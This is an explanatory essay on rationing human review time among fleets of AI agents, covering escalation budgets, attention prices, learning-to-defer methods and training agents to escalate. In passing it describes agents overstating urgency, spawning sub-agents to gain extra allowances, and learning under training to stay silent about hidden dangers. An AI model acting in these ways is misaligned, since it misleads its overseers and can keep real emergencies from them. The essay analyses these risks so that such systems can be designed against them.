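A separate model can rank the waiting cases instead of relying on each agent's label. It can compare the passwords alert with the question about database design and apply the same standard to both. If it tends to overrate urgency, it probably overrates both, which distorts the order less than 30 agents with different standards would. It could also use information about what the reviewer is working on, which Hochstein says the agents lack.

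No study here measures how well models compare urgency, but tests of how they judge finished work suggest that the choice of model matters. Suvarna and colleagues had models pick the best of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each task. A random pick succeeded 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have reached 85%. GLM-5.2 reached 65%, while two small models reached 54% and 55%. The models scored each attempt separately, so comparing attempts directly might work better or worse.

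The ranking model may also favour some agents. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex gave estimates 23 points higher for its own work than for other models' work, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured GPT's work over its own by 19 points. Hiding which model wrote a case may not remove such preferences if they come from the writing style.

Agreement between models can be falsely reassuring. When the three models predicted before the work whether a task would succeed, they agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, but 38% of the shared predictions were right. A ranking model might likewise do better if told to look for reasons a case can't wait, and then for reasons it can.

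### Evidence in place of adjectives

An agent can call any problem "critical", but faking a log that other software can check is harder. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with *verifiable disclosure*, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. Many real messages fall between these extremes.

The agent reporting the exposed passwords could attach the page's address and the server's access log. A program could confirm that the page is public and count the visitors from outside the company. It could also check a claimed deadline against the release calendar, look for a recent backup when an agent claims that a deletion is reversible, and count how many other agents are waiting for the answer. The reviewer would see the results without having to read the log.

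When evidence is easy to attach, its absence is also informative. An agent that reports a public leak without an address probably has a weaker case than one that includes it. The exception is an emergency that the agent can't document, perhaps because the failure also cut off its access to the logs. Requiring evidence for every urgent label would delay the response to those emergencies, so teams should let agents explain why evidence is missing and check how often the explanations are true.

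Verification doesn't stop selective reporting. An agent could attach the log entry that makes its case look alarming and leave out the one showing that the server holds only test data. A fixed form with a field for each of the six facts makes such omissions easier to notice. Two of the fields, the size of a future loss and the agent's confidence, are estimates that nobody can check immediately, so a team has to judge them by the agent's past accuracy.

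## Fleet-wide budgets and prices for escalation

Honest labels and a good ranking show a reviewer which case to take next, but they don't reduce the number of cases. An organisation can keep that number down with an *escalation budget*, which limits how much reviewer attention an agent, a group of agents or the fleet may use in a given period. It can also charge for each escalation or slow the agents down.

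| Instrument | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | Each agent may escalate a fixed number of times | One agent's unused share doesn't help another |
| Pooled budget | All agents draw on one allowance | Agents that ask a lot can use it up |
| Refilling tokens | An escalation takes a token, and agents gain new ones at a steady rate | Agents may save tokens and spend them all at once |
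| Reserve | The team keeps some review time free for emergencies | Reviewers may have idle time |
| Price | Each escalation counts against the agent's objective or its tokens | Some agents ignore prices |
| Slowing or pausing | Agents wait, or stop, when reviewers fall behind | Useful work stops too |

Tokens limit the average load better than they limit surges. If each of 30 agents gains a token every two hours, together they can't sustain more than 15 cases an hour. But if each can save up to three tokens, an outage could lead them to send 90 cases at once, which would take a reviewer who handles 20 an hour four and a half hours to clear. If each can hold only one token, the largest surge is 30 cases.

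### Two agents and four reviews

Suppose a reviewer has time for four more cases today. A case's value is the expected loss a review would prevent. Agent A has cases worth 9, 8 and 7, and agent B has cases worth 3, 2 and 1.

With a quota of two reviews each, A sends its cases worth 9 and 8, B sends its cases worth 3 and 2, and the total is 22. With a pooled budget of four reviews, the reviewer can take A's three cases and B's best one, for a total of 27. The quota loses 5 because it uses a review on B's case worth 2 instead of A's case worth 7.

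The pool yields 27 only if someone compares the cases. If all six arrive in random order and the reviewer takes the first four, the expected total is 20, worse than under the quota, which at least makes each agent choose among its own cases. If B sends everything before A sends its best case, the total is 15. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) discusses the same weakness in budgets for computing and model use, where simple limits prevent overspending but don't necessarily lead people to spend well.

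Keeping one of the four reviews in reserve means giving up B's case worth 3. The reserve is worthwhile if an emergency worth 50 has more than a 6% chance of arriving later in the day. A reviewer who can put routine work off until tomorrow doesn't need a reserve, because the emergency can go first.

### The price of attention

The *price of attention* is 3, the value of the last case that fits into the pooled budget. If each escalation costs 3 points and agents send only cases worth at least that much, A sends three cases and B sends one. The total is again 27, without anyone comparing the two agents' lists.

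The price depends on what else is waiting. Suppose agent C joins with cases worth 6, 5 and 4. The best four cases are now worth 9, 8, 7 and 6, so the price rises to 6 and B should send nothing. If a second reviewer then doubles the capacity to eight cases, the price falls to 2.

In a continuous stream, an extra case mostly delays other cases and seldom excludes one, so the price should equal the congestion cost, as Naor's toll did. In the earlier example of 30 agents and one reviewer, a 20% rise in load, from 15 cases an hour to 18, makes that cost seven and a half times as high. A fixed charge set for a quiet period will therefore be far too low when the load rises.

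### Setting the price from the queue

A controller can find the price by counting the cases left waiting, without knowing what any case is worth. Suppose the same six cases from A and B come up every hour, the reviewer takes the four most valuable, and the next hour's price is one point per case still waiting. C joins in the fourth hour.

| Hour | Price | Cases sent | Cases reviewed | Left waiting |
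|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 (C joins) | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The price settles at 3 and then at 6, as before. But a backlog keeps it at those levels, so a few low-value cases wait indefinitely. A base charge of 3 points, plus an amount that grows with the queue, would have avoided any backlog until C arrived.

A controller that reacts too strongly does more harm. If it set the price at ten points per waiting case, the two cases left over from the first hour would raise the price to 20. No agent would ask about anything in the second hour, even the case worth 9, so the reviewer would clear the two leftover cases and sit idle. The price would then drop to zero and all six cases would come back. Identical agents make such swings more likely because they all respond to a new price in the same way at the same time.

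Pausing is a cruder version of the same idea: agents can escalate without restriction until the queue reaches a limit, and then not at all. *Optimal Queue Design* (Che and Tercieux, 2023) offers some theoretical support for this. It studies how best to ration a scarce service when customers must be willing to join the queue and stay in it. Under a mild condition, the best rule is to admit customers until the queue reaches a certain length and never remove anyone afterwards. But a limit that treats all cases alike also keeps out emergencies, so a team should pause the agents with the least important work first.

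### Prices that make honest labels worthwhile

A price can also give agents a reason to label their cases truthfully. In Mendelson and Whang (1990), *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, users choose from a menu of priority levels, each with its own price. The system can't see how urgent a user's job is. Each price equals the harm that one more job at that level does to everybody else:

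price of a level = sum over all levels of (cost of an hour's delay × arrivals per hour × extra wait caused by one more job)

The reviewer in the earlier example gets two urgent cases and 16 routine ones an hour, and handles the urgent ones first. If delay again does ten times as much harm to an urgent case as to a routine one, the formula gives an urgent label a price equal to 5 hours of delay to a routine case, and a routine label a price of 4.5 hours.

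The urgent label therefore carries a charge 30 minutes higher and shortens the wait by 27 minutes. That isn't worthwhile for a routine case, but each minute of waiting counts tenfold for an urgent one, so the label saves the equivalent of 4.5 hours. Each agent therefore does best by labeling its cases truthfully.

This works because reordering only moves delay between cases. If a routine case jumps ahead and saves 27 minutes, other cases together lose 27 minutes. Most of that delay falls on routine cases, but about 20 seconds fall on urgent ones and count tenfold, so the charge is equivalent to 30 minutes of routine delay. Dolan (1978) had already proved that users do best to reveal their true delay cost when the charge equals the delay cost they impose on others. In Mendelson and Whang's model, users also decide whether to ask at all, so the same prices determine the order of cases and limit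 how many are submitted.

The result needs every kind of case to take the same average time to review. The textbook *To Queue or Not to Queue* explains what changes otherwise. The organisation then has to bill for the actual length of the review, t, as well as for the label:

charge = A × t + B × t²

A depends on the label, and B is the same for everyone. The squared term is there because a longer review delays more cases, and each for longer. Simply multiplying a charge for the label by a charge for the length can't make honesty the best choice for everyone.

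The organisation also has to know how many cases of each kind arrive and how much delay costs each kind, unless it runs an auction. In an auction, customers name their own payments and those who pay more go first. Each ends up paying for exactly the delay it causes, again provided that review times don't differ by type. *Price and Service Discrimination in Queuing Systems* extends the result on honest labelling to schedules that shift priorities as the queue changes, but only if each customer is too small to affect the queue alone. Thirty copies of one model reacting to the same outage may behave more like one large customer, which would break this condition.

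All of these results assume agents that know how urgent their cases are and mind paying. Language models often fail on both counts.

### Limiting how often an agent can claim urgency

An organisation can also keep labels honest without charging anything. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, describe two people who vote on a question and break ties by tossing a coin. It would be better to let whoever cares more win a tie, but then both would always claim to care a lot. If they vote on two questions and each may claim to care strongly about only one, they have to show which matters more to them.

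The general version covers many decisions at once. Each participant must make each claim exactly as often as that claim is expected to be true. If a tenth of an agent's cases are usually urgent, it must label ten of its next 100 cases urgent. It can't gain by labelling a routine case urgent, because that takes the label away from a case that needs it more. As the number of decisions (K) grows, the share of false claims shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to 1/√K. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness, but the share of false claims still shrinks towards zero.

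Some claims have to be false because the actual number of urgent cases is seldom exactly average. This matters more for a fleet than the theorem suggests. If each case independently has a 10% chance of being urgent, even an agent that is as truthful as possible mislabels this many:

| Cases covered by one budget | All cases with a wrong label | Urgent cases without an urgent label |
|---|---|---|
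| 10 | 7% | 35% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 4% |

With 100 cases, only one label in 40 is wrong, but one emergency in eight goes unlabelled. Pooling the budgets of many similar agents helps because their total number of emergencies is more predictable than the number any one agent faces.

The theorem also assumes that the decisions are independent, that the organiser knows how often each claim should be true, and that each participant can judge its own case without knowing what the others know. An outage breaks the first assumption by making many cases urgent at once. A new kind of task breaks the second, because nobody yet knows how many emergencies it produces. When decisions come one after another, participants must also care enough about later ones to save their claims, because they can use each claim only once.

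### Tokens where money makes no sense

The organisation can issue an artificial currency that buys only reviewer time. Real money works badly for a fleet because an agent has no use for it, and if the agent's department pays, the department with the largest budget gets the most attention.

*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of scheme. In the first, tokens have a fixed value, typically one token for one use. Engelmann and Grimm, for example, gave people in an experiment 20 tokens for 40 rounds, because their need was high in half of the rounds on average. This resembles Jackson and Sonnenschein's limit on claims. In the second, people bid, and the price depends on demand. According to the paper, fixed-value tokens are a poor way to find out how urgent people's needs are when urgency changes over time.

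In a *karma* scheme, the payments go back to other users, so someone who gives way today can bid more tomorrow. Practical experience is limited. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) names only one real-world example of a similar idea, the system American food banks use to choose among donations.

People in such schemes save because they expect to need the resource again. An agent that works on one task and then stops has no later use for its tokens, so it may as well spend them all. Someone has to give unspent tokens a value, either by stating it in the agent's instructions or by having the agent learn a price during training.

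Tokens should belong to a task or an owner, because an agent could otherwise launch ten sub-agents and collect ten allowances. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department in August 2026, recommends limiting how many sub-agents can run at once. The limit is meant to contain sub-agents that keep running after their parent has stopped, but it would also make it harder for an agent to collect extra allowances.

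### When an emergency finds the budget spent

Suppose a coding agent has a budget of three questions a day. It uses them to ask about a file name, a page layout and a database design, and then it finds exposed passwords. If the budget is a hard limit, the agent can't report them. This may be the worst way for a budget to fail, because the reviewers see a short queue and have no sign that anything is wrong.

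An unlimited channel for emergencies prevents it. Agents can always raise an alarm, and someone later audits a sample of the alarms. Agents could abuse the channel by calling everything an emergency. If a false alarm saves an agent 27 minutes of waiting and the team audits one alarm in five, the penalty must outweigh 2 hours and 15 minutes of waiting to deter false alarms. A penalty that large may also deter an agent from reporting a real emergency when it is uncertain. The team can reduce that risk by penalising an alarm only when the agent's log shows no reasonable grounds for it. The audits also take reviewer time, but they can wait for a quiet hour.

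Borrowing lets an agent exceed its budget now and escalate less later, which helps when it meets an unlucky cluster of hard cases. But an agent that is about to finish can borrow without ever escalating less later. This is always true of a sub-agent that exists for ten minutes, so the debt has to pass to the owner. Debt can also prevent an agent from escalating the next emergency. After a bad night, an honest agent may owe a week's worth of escalations, and the team would have to cancel whatever part of the debt was justified.

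A soft price never blocks a case, so an emergency worth 50 still goes through when the price is 6, or even 20. If the system uses agents' own estimates to decide which cases are worth the price, agents can abuse it by overstating what their cases are worth. A price also deters agents that underestimate a danger. An overconfident agent that thinks the exposed passwords matter about as much as a broken link won't spend 6 points to report them, though it might have reported them if there were no price.

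The emergency channel seems the safest of the three, because an agent that misuses it takes a few minutes of the reviewers' time, while misjudged debts and prices can keep an emergency from reaching them. A team can also exempt alerts from the budget and apply hard limits only to clarifying questions, where the agent can often make a reasonable guess instead.

### Limits on review load and alarm rates

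*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that an organisation should define the most reviews each reviewer can sustain in a period, separately for each level of risk. Above that limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. The paper also lists signals to watch, including the age of the oldest requests, approvals per hour, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule the agent. It gives no numbers, so each organisation has to find its own.

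Chemical plants and refineries have had numbers for years. The main sources are EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, and the American standard ISA-18.2. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets for one operator's console:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal operation | About one alarm per ten minutes |
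| Most alarms in any ten minutes | Ten |
| Time in an alarm flood | Under 1% |
| Mix of priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high |

The first target is based on the roughly ten minutes an operator needs to understand an alarm, act on it and see the plant recover. According to *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), EEMUA 191 also advises that operators spend no more than a third of their time on alarms. Six reviews an hour at three minutes each would take 18 minutes, just under a third of the hour. The reviewer in the earlier examples, who handles 20 cases an hour, spends the full hour on reviews.

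Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* notes that these targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. They don't come from controlled experiments. EEMUA has since published a new edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), but a team reviewing code or contracts would still have to find its own limits.

When an eleventh alarm in ten minutes exceeds a plant's target, it still sounds. Engineers respond to the breach by finding out which alarms go off needlessly and removing or adjusting them, so no alarm stays silent because others have used up a budget. The IChemE Safety Centre likewise treats too many high-priority alarms as a sign that either the plant is very unsafe or someone has assigned the priorities wrongly. Wrong priorities are common. In a dissertation on industrial alarm data, Hills found high-priority labels five to six times as often as the standards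 recommend.

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A team that pauses agents could also use two thresholds, for instance pausing them at ten waiting cases and restarting them at five. With a single threshold, agents would stop and start with every case.

Cutting the number of alarms also has risks. The 2016 guidance warns that engineers who chase the most frequent alarms may never examine the rare, serious ones. One company removed or downgraded several alarms on the advice of experienced operators, then had to restore some when a safety assessment showed that the plant's protection depended on them. A team that drops a type of escalation because reviewers always approve it could make the same mistake.

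### Apache DataFusion's flood of pull requests

Apache DataFusion is an open-source engine for querying data, and anyone can propose changes to its code by opening a *pull request*. Lamb (2026), one of the project's reviewers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that about 300 pull requests were open in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of people opening their first one each month had more than tripled since June. Coding agents given short prompts almost certainly wrote most of the new pull requests. One account opened 12 in under three hours.

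Writing a pull request used to take more effort than reviewing one. That effort limited submissions, because few people would spend days on a change they didn't care about. Agents removed that limit, but reviewers still had to do the same amount of reading.

The maintainers then limited contributors who can't edit the code directly to three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts. They now turn away fully autonomous agents and close a pull request sooner if its author doesn't reply or pastes in unedited agent output. They also moved the automatic tests to the contributors' own accounts. Before that, the project's tests had taken more than seven hours to start on some days, and afterwards they ran within minutes.

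The limit of three slows people down when reviewers are slow, because each contributor has to wait for a decision or withdraw a request before sending more. It also makes contributors choose what to send. But it doesn't cap the total, since 167 accounts with three requests each would fill a list of 500, and a determined person could open several accounts. It holds back careful contributors too. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* describes a list of trusted people who are exempt, and explains that requests an agent opens count towards its user's limit.

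The number of open pull requests was still climbing when Lamb wrote on 1 December, but nobody knows how high it would have gone without the limits. The effect on the tests is clearer, and the maintainers had shifted that whole burden to the people who caused it.

The game engine Godot announced a policy that requires newcomers, meaning anyone with three or fewer accepted pull requests, to get permission before adding a feature (Godot, 2026). A company could similarly give a new type of agent a small escalation budget until its escalations have proved useful.

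### Running fewer agents

All these instruments ration attention among agents that are already running. Osmani, a software engineer, argues in *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026) that people should start fewer agents, only as many as they can review properly, which he puts at a "low single digit" for most people. He compares the reviewer to the one part of a program that can't run in parallel. Speeding up the other parts only lengthens the queue of work waiting for it.

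In the earlier fan-out example, six agents were enough to keep one person fully busy, at 12 reviews an hour. With 20 such agents, the person still does 12 reviews an hour, but each agent waits 70 minutes for a review after each stretch of work. The person also has more unfinished tasks to keep in mind, and the waiting work may go out of date.

Starting fewer agents requires no labels, tokens or audits, and it can't block an urgent escalation, because tasks that haven't started don't produce any. But it gives the reviewer fewer cases to choose from. Adding C to A and B, for example, raised the value of the best four cases from 27 to 30. Extra agents can therefore be worthwhile if comparing their cases takes little time and leaving some unreviewed does no harm. The limit also mostly doesn't apply to agents whose work a program can check.

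Osmani's figure comes from his own experience, and people who review short, similar tasks may manage more. A team can use the price of attention to find its own limit. At a price of 6, none of B's cases is worth sending to a reviewer, so its owner should stop B unless it can do useful work without one.

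## Training agents to escalate with the whole fleet in mind

A price on attention does nothing if agents ignore it, and stating it in their instructions may not be enough. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* tested six models with the stated cost of a question ranging from 1 to 10. The best policy was to stop asking once the cost reached about 5.3, but none of the models adjusted to the cost. One asked every time. Another asked in 11% or 89% of cases, depending on the wording of the prompt but not on the cost. Training can teach a model to respond to the price.

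### Rewards for asking

The simplest method rewards the agent for success and subtracts a charge for each question:

reward = success − price × number of questions

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on ambiguous questions, such as how many basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. The model could guess, list several answers or ask one clarifying question. A second language model played the user. The reward included a penalty for asking a clarifying question, which was stated in the prompt, and another for long answers. Because a lucky guess can earn a high reward, the researchers trained the model on the action with the highest average reward across all the meanings of a question.

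They compared it with larger Gemini models that had the same prices in their prompts but no such training. The table shows how often each asked, with accuracy scored from 0 to 100:

| | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 55% | 43% | 18% |

As the penalty for asking rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions, while the trained model asked fewer. The trained model also adjusted smoothly to penalties not used in training.

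The trained model's individual choices were less reliable than these averages. When the price rose from 0 to 20, it switched correctly on only 45% of the questions where its best action changed. A fleet trained this way might send fewer questions when reviewers are busy, but it would drop some that it should have sent.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, studied longer tasks in programming and database work. They removed three to five facts from each task or made them vague. Agents could discover these gaps only by starting work. With all the facts, four leading models solved 75% to 89% of tasks at least once in three attempts. When the models had to decide what to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. The researchers also tested GPT-5.5, which reached 29%.

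The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each useless or repeated one. The model also received a final reward equal to the share of missing facts it had asked about. On 30 held-out tasks in each field, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about when to ask. But with only 30 tasks, one more success raises the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

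That reward strongly encourages questions. If four facts are missing, a useful question adds 0.3 plus a quarter point at the end, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful. An agent could ask five useless questions for every useful one and still gain reward overall. This may be reasonable when each agent has its own person to ask, especially as most of the models tested asked too little, but thirty such agents sharing one reviewer could send more questions than the reviewer can answer.

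### Learning to defer

In *learning to defer*, a system learns which cases a model should decide and which it should pass to a person. The difference from a plain reward for asking is that the system also learns how often the person is wrong. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, state the standard rule, which is to choose whoever has the lowest total of:

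expected loss from errors + fee for consulting them

Suppose each error carries a penalty of 10 and each review carries a penalty of 1 for the reviewer's time. If the model is wrong 20% of the time on a certain kind of case and the reviewer 5%, the average penalty is 2 when the model decides and 1.5 when the reviewer does, so the reviewer should decide. If the reviewer is tired and wrong 12% of the time, the reviewer's average penalty rises to 2.2 and the model should decide.

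Montreuil and colleagues extend the rule so that the system also chooses what information to get for the expert. A less accurate expert can be the better choice if one document improves that person's judgement enough to justify getting it. For agents, this could mean that a program fetches the server log before a junior reviewer sees an alert.

A fixed penalty for deferring discourages deferral but doesn't limit the number of cases deferred. If one reviewer is the best choice for every case, the rule sends every case to that person.

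#### Limits for each reviewer

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds such limits in a method called DeCCaF. One model estimates the chance that a case is fraudulent, and another estimates each analyst's chance of judging it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases, within each analyst's limit for that batch. Only this last step uses the limits, so a manager can change them when an analyst is away without retraining either model.

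Assigning a batch of cases together can produce more correct decisions than giving each case in turn to the best person available. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one case. Ana would be right 95% of the time on the first case and 90% on the second, while Ben would be right 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. If Ana gets the first case because she is better at it, Ben has to take the second, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Swapping their cases raises that number to 1.8.

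The researchers tested DeCCaF on bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts and a classifier each taking about a tenth of the alerts. In the main setting, missing a fraud counted as about 17 times as bad as rejecting an honest customer. The baselines included random assignment and a method that gave each case to the best analyst with room left. Across six combinations of alert rate and error weights, DeCCaF's average weighted error was 6% to 15% lower than the best-analyst method's. In one of the six, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, because the models couldn't predict which analysts would be right.

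Alves and colleagues also warn that the system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose record would then look worse than another analyst's. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would also provide fresh training data.

#### Learning who is good at what during the work

DeCCaF needs past decisions to learn from. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, developed a method that learns while it assigns. Each person or model has a target share of the cases. The researchers prove that the best policy sends each case to whoever has the highest value of:

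expected accuracy − that person's or model's price

The second term is a shadow price. Nobody knows the right shadow prices at the start, so the method keeps a running total of how far each person or model is above its target and multiplies that total by a constant to get the shadow price.

Suppose a reviewer should get 10% of cases and a model 90%, and both counts start at zero. With the constant of 0.5 that the researchers used, after the reviewer takes a case, the reviewer gets the next one only if they are at least 45 percentage points more likely than the model to be right. Each case the model takes lowers that threshold by ten points. After five such cases the threshold is below zero, so the reviewer gets the next case even if the two are equally accurate.

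The new method made fewer errors than a baseline that assigned cases at random in the same proportions. This held at every division of work on image, text and tabular tasks, including one that paired a neural network with the recorded answers of a human annotator. In a test with two classifiers reading medical images, the method had an error rate of about 23% when the classifiers shared the work equally. A benchmark that had access to all the answers in advance and no limits had an error rate of 16%, so some of the gap comes from having to learn while assigning cases.

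The method assumes that the right answer becomes known as soon as someone has decided. That is often false for agents' work, where people may not discover a bad approval until weeks later, if ever. The targets are also long-run averages, so they don't prevent a surge.

#### Deferring to someone who tires

The methods above assume that a reviewer is as accurate on the hundredth case as on the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their system, FALCON, accounts for how many cases the reviewer has already handled. In their simulations, experts improve briefly as they warm up, then get worse, and recover only between sessions.

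FALCON learns by trial and error to make as many correct decisions as possible while keeping the share of cases deferred to the person within a set range. During training, one penalty rises when the system defers too much and another when it defers too little.

The table shows results for sorting images into 100 categories. The score is roughly the accuracy averaged over every possible division of work between the AI and the person, and each method trained on the fatigue pattern it then faced:

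| How the simulated expert tires | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| At a normal rate | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Quickly | 67.4 | 72.4 |

Planning for fatigue helped most when the expert tired quickly. FALCON also did best when the researchers replaced their own fatigue curve with one from a study of radiologists, who caught 78% of cases at the start of a session and 66% after 100 readings. But these results depend on the number of cases handled predicting accuracy well, and the English mammogram readers did not find fewer cancers as a session went on.

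In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) make the system follow the expert's recent record, so it can adapt to someone who recovers after lunch. In tests with simulated experts, this beat a standard method that ignored time. But the system only learns whether the expert was right on cases it deferred, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't detect when that person has recovered. It also needs someone to check the expert's decisions soon afterwards.

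In all of these methods, somebody decides every case immediately. None of them penalizes the time a case waits, which is the main harm in an overloaded queue, or lets an agent do other work while a case waits.

### Robot fleets that learn from a few supervisors

Roboticists have come closer to the fleet problem. In 2022, Ryan Hoque and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley introduced Fleet-DAgger, a family of methods for many robots that share one control program and a few remote supervisors. When a supervisor takes over a robot, the recording helps train the shared program. A good intervention therefore reduces future requests from the whole fleet, a benefit that ordinary queueing models leave out.

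At each step, the system ranks the robots and assigns supervisors to those at the top. The researchers' ranking combined three signals: whether a robot had broken a constraint and needed a reset, the uncertainty in the program's choice of next action, and the robot's estimated chance of failing. They judged each method by its *return on human effort*, which is roughly the fleet's reward divided by the human help it uses. In simulations with 100 robots, their ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the baselines. They also tested it with four real robot arms and two remote human supervisors.

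A ratio like this can favour a fleet that does little. If one fleet finishes 100 tasks with ten hours of help and another finishes 20 with one hour, the second finishes twice as many tasks per hour of help but leaves 80 undone. The measure makes most sense for comparing fleets that have the same number of supervisors and keep them equally busy.

Supervisors may also teach different ways of doing the same task, and averaging two good methods can produce a bad one. Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning, a 2023 follow-up from the same group, handles such disagreements. In a block-pushing test with real robots, its return on human effort was 4.5 times that of earlier methods. Reviewers of code and contracts disagree too, so agents that learn from their answers would face the same problem.

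### A shared objective

For a fleet of language-model agents, the training problem combines these pieces:

maximise the value of all the agents' work, after subtracting the harm from mistakes and delays, while average load stays at or below a target

The target has to be below capacity, because waits become long well before load reaches it.

A standard way to train under such a limit is to subtract a price for each escalation and adjust it after every round:

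new price = old price + step × (load − target), but never below zero

This penalty for escalating a case is called a *Lagrange multiplier*. If 30 agents send 18 cases an hour against a target of 15, the penalty rises until they send fewer. If they send 12, it falls, possibly to zero. FALCON adjusts its penalties in the same way, though for one person and one model.

If the penalty for escalating accounts for the whole effect on other agents, each agent can train separately on its own result minus its own penalties. A single average penalty can't capture that effect, because the harm from congestion changes with the load.

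### Which escalation helped the fleet

Rewarding every agent for the fleet's total result would also align their interests, but the signal would be mostly noise. Suppose the results of the other 29 agents each vary independently by about ten hours of work a day. Their total then varies by about 54 hours. If one agent's question reduces the fleet's output by three hours of work, detecting that loss reliably would take thousands of days of results. Working out how much each action contributed to a shared result is called *credit assignment*.

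One answer is to compare the fleet's result with what it would have been without the escalation:

credit = fleet's result with the escalation − fleet's result without it

Researchers call this a *difference reward*. Suppose an answer saves an agent two hours of rework, and an hour of delay to any agent is as bad as an hour of rework. The delays come from the earlier example of 30 agents and one reviewer:

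| | 15 cases an hour | 18 cases an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rework saved | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| The agent's own wait | 0.2 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Delay to others | 0.6 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Effect on the agent's own task | +1.8 hours | +1.5 hours |
| Effect on the fleet | +1.2 hours | −3 hours |

An agent trained on its own task would learn to ask in both situations. With the difference reward, it would learn to ask only in the first, if it could tell the two apart.

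The delay is easier to work out than what the agent would have done without the answer. A program can calculate the delay by removing one case from the log, moving the later ones earlier and adding up the time saved. To find out what the agent would have done, the team can rerun a simulated task with the question blocked, but in live work it has to estimate the outcome from similar tasks.

Removing one escalation at a time also gives misleading credit when several agents report the same problem. If ten agents report an outage, removing any one report changes nothing, because the reviewer still hears from the other nine. Each report then gets no credit, or negative credit if duplicates take time to read. Identical agents could all learn to stay silent some of the time, and occasionally none would report the outage. Merging duplicates and sharing the credit among the agents that reported the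 problem would avoid this.

### Whether agents should see the queue

The same question helped the fleet at 15 cases an hour and harmed it at 18, so an agent needs some information about the queue. Showing every agent the exact queue length could cause new surges, because identical agents may all ask as soon as the queue is empty. An agent that can see the other cases' urgency labels can also learn to label its own case as slightly more urgent.

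A current price gives an agent most of the information it needs, and a controller can smooth the price to prevent sudden jumps. Berant and colleagues showed that a model can learn to use a price in its prompt. Alternatively, agents can submit questions without any information about the queue, and a central controller can hold or release them. This avoids training each agent to judge congestion, but the controller then needs information about each question's value.

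### How the training can go wrong

#### Agents stop asking

An agent in training is penalized every time it asks a question, but staying silent rarely causes harm. Suppose the penalty for asking is 1, and one case in 100 hides a danger that brings a penalty of 500 if the agent doesn't ask. Asking avoids a penalty of 5 per case on average, so the agent should ask. But about 60% of batches of 50 cases contain no danger, and in those batches an agent that never asks scores highest. Averaging over many batches should correct this, unless the developers cap extreme penalties to keep training stable. With a cap of 50, asking appears to avoid an average penalty of only 0.5, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the agent learns to stay silent.

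An agent that stops asking also stops getting answers that could show it what it is missing. FALCON's second penalty and the target shares of Wu and colleagues guard against this by keeping some cases going to the person, but both can force escalations when there is nothing worth asking. Trinh and colleagues describe a safeguard that gives no end-of-task reward to an agent that finds none of the missing facts, but their formula would give that agent zero anyway.

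Before penalizing questions, a team should find out whether its agents ask too many or too few. In the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing facts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% but wasted almost two-thirds of its questions. A penalty might improve Gemini 3.1 Pro but would probably make GPT-5.3-Codex worse.

#### The policy fits one staffing level

An agent trained with four reviewers on duty may ask for help far too often at night, when there is only one. FALCON has this weakness because the permitted range of deferrals is fixed during training and isn't given to the system as an input. DeCCaF's limits can change from one batch to the next. Agents given a price as an input can adapt too, but the new prices that Berant and colleagues tested fell between those used in training. In an outage, the right price may be far above any used in training, so training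 should include simulated outages and staff shortages.

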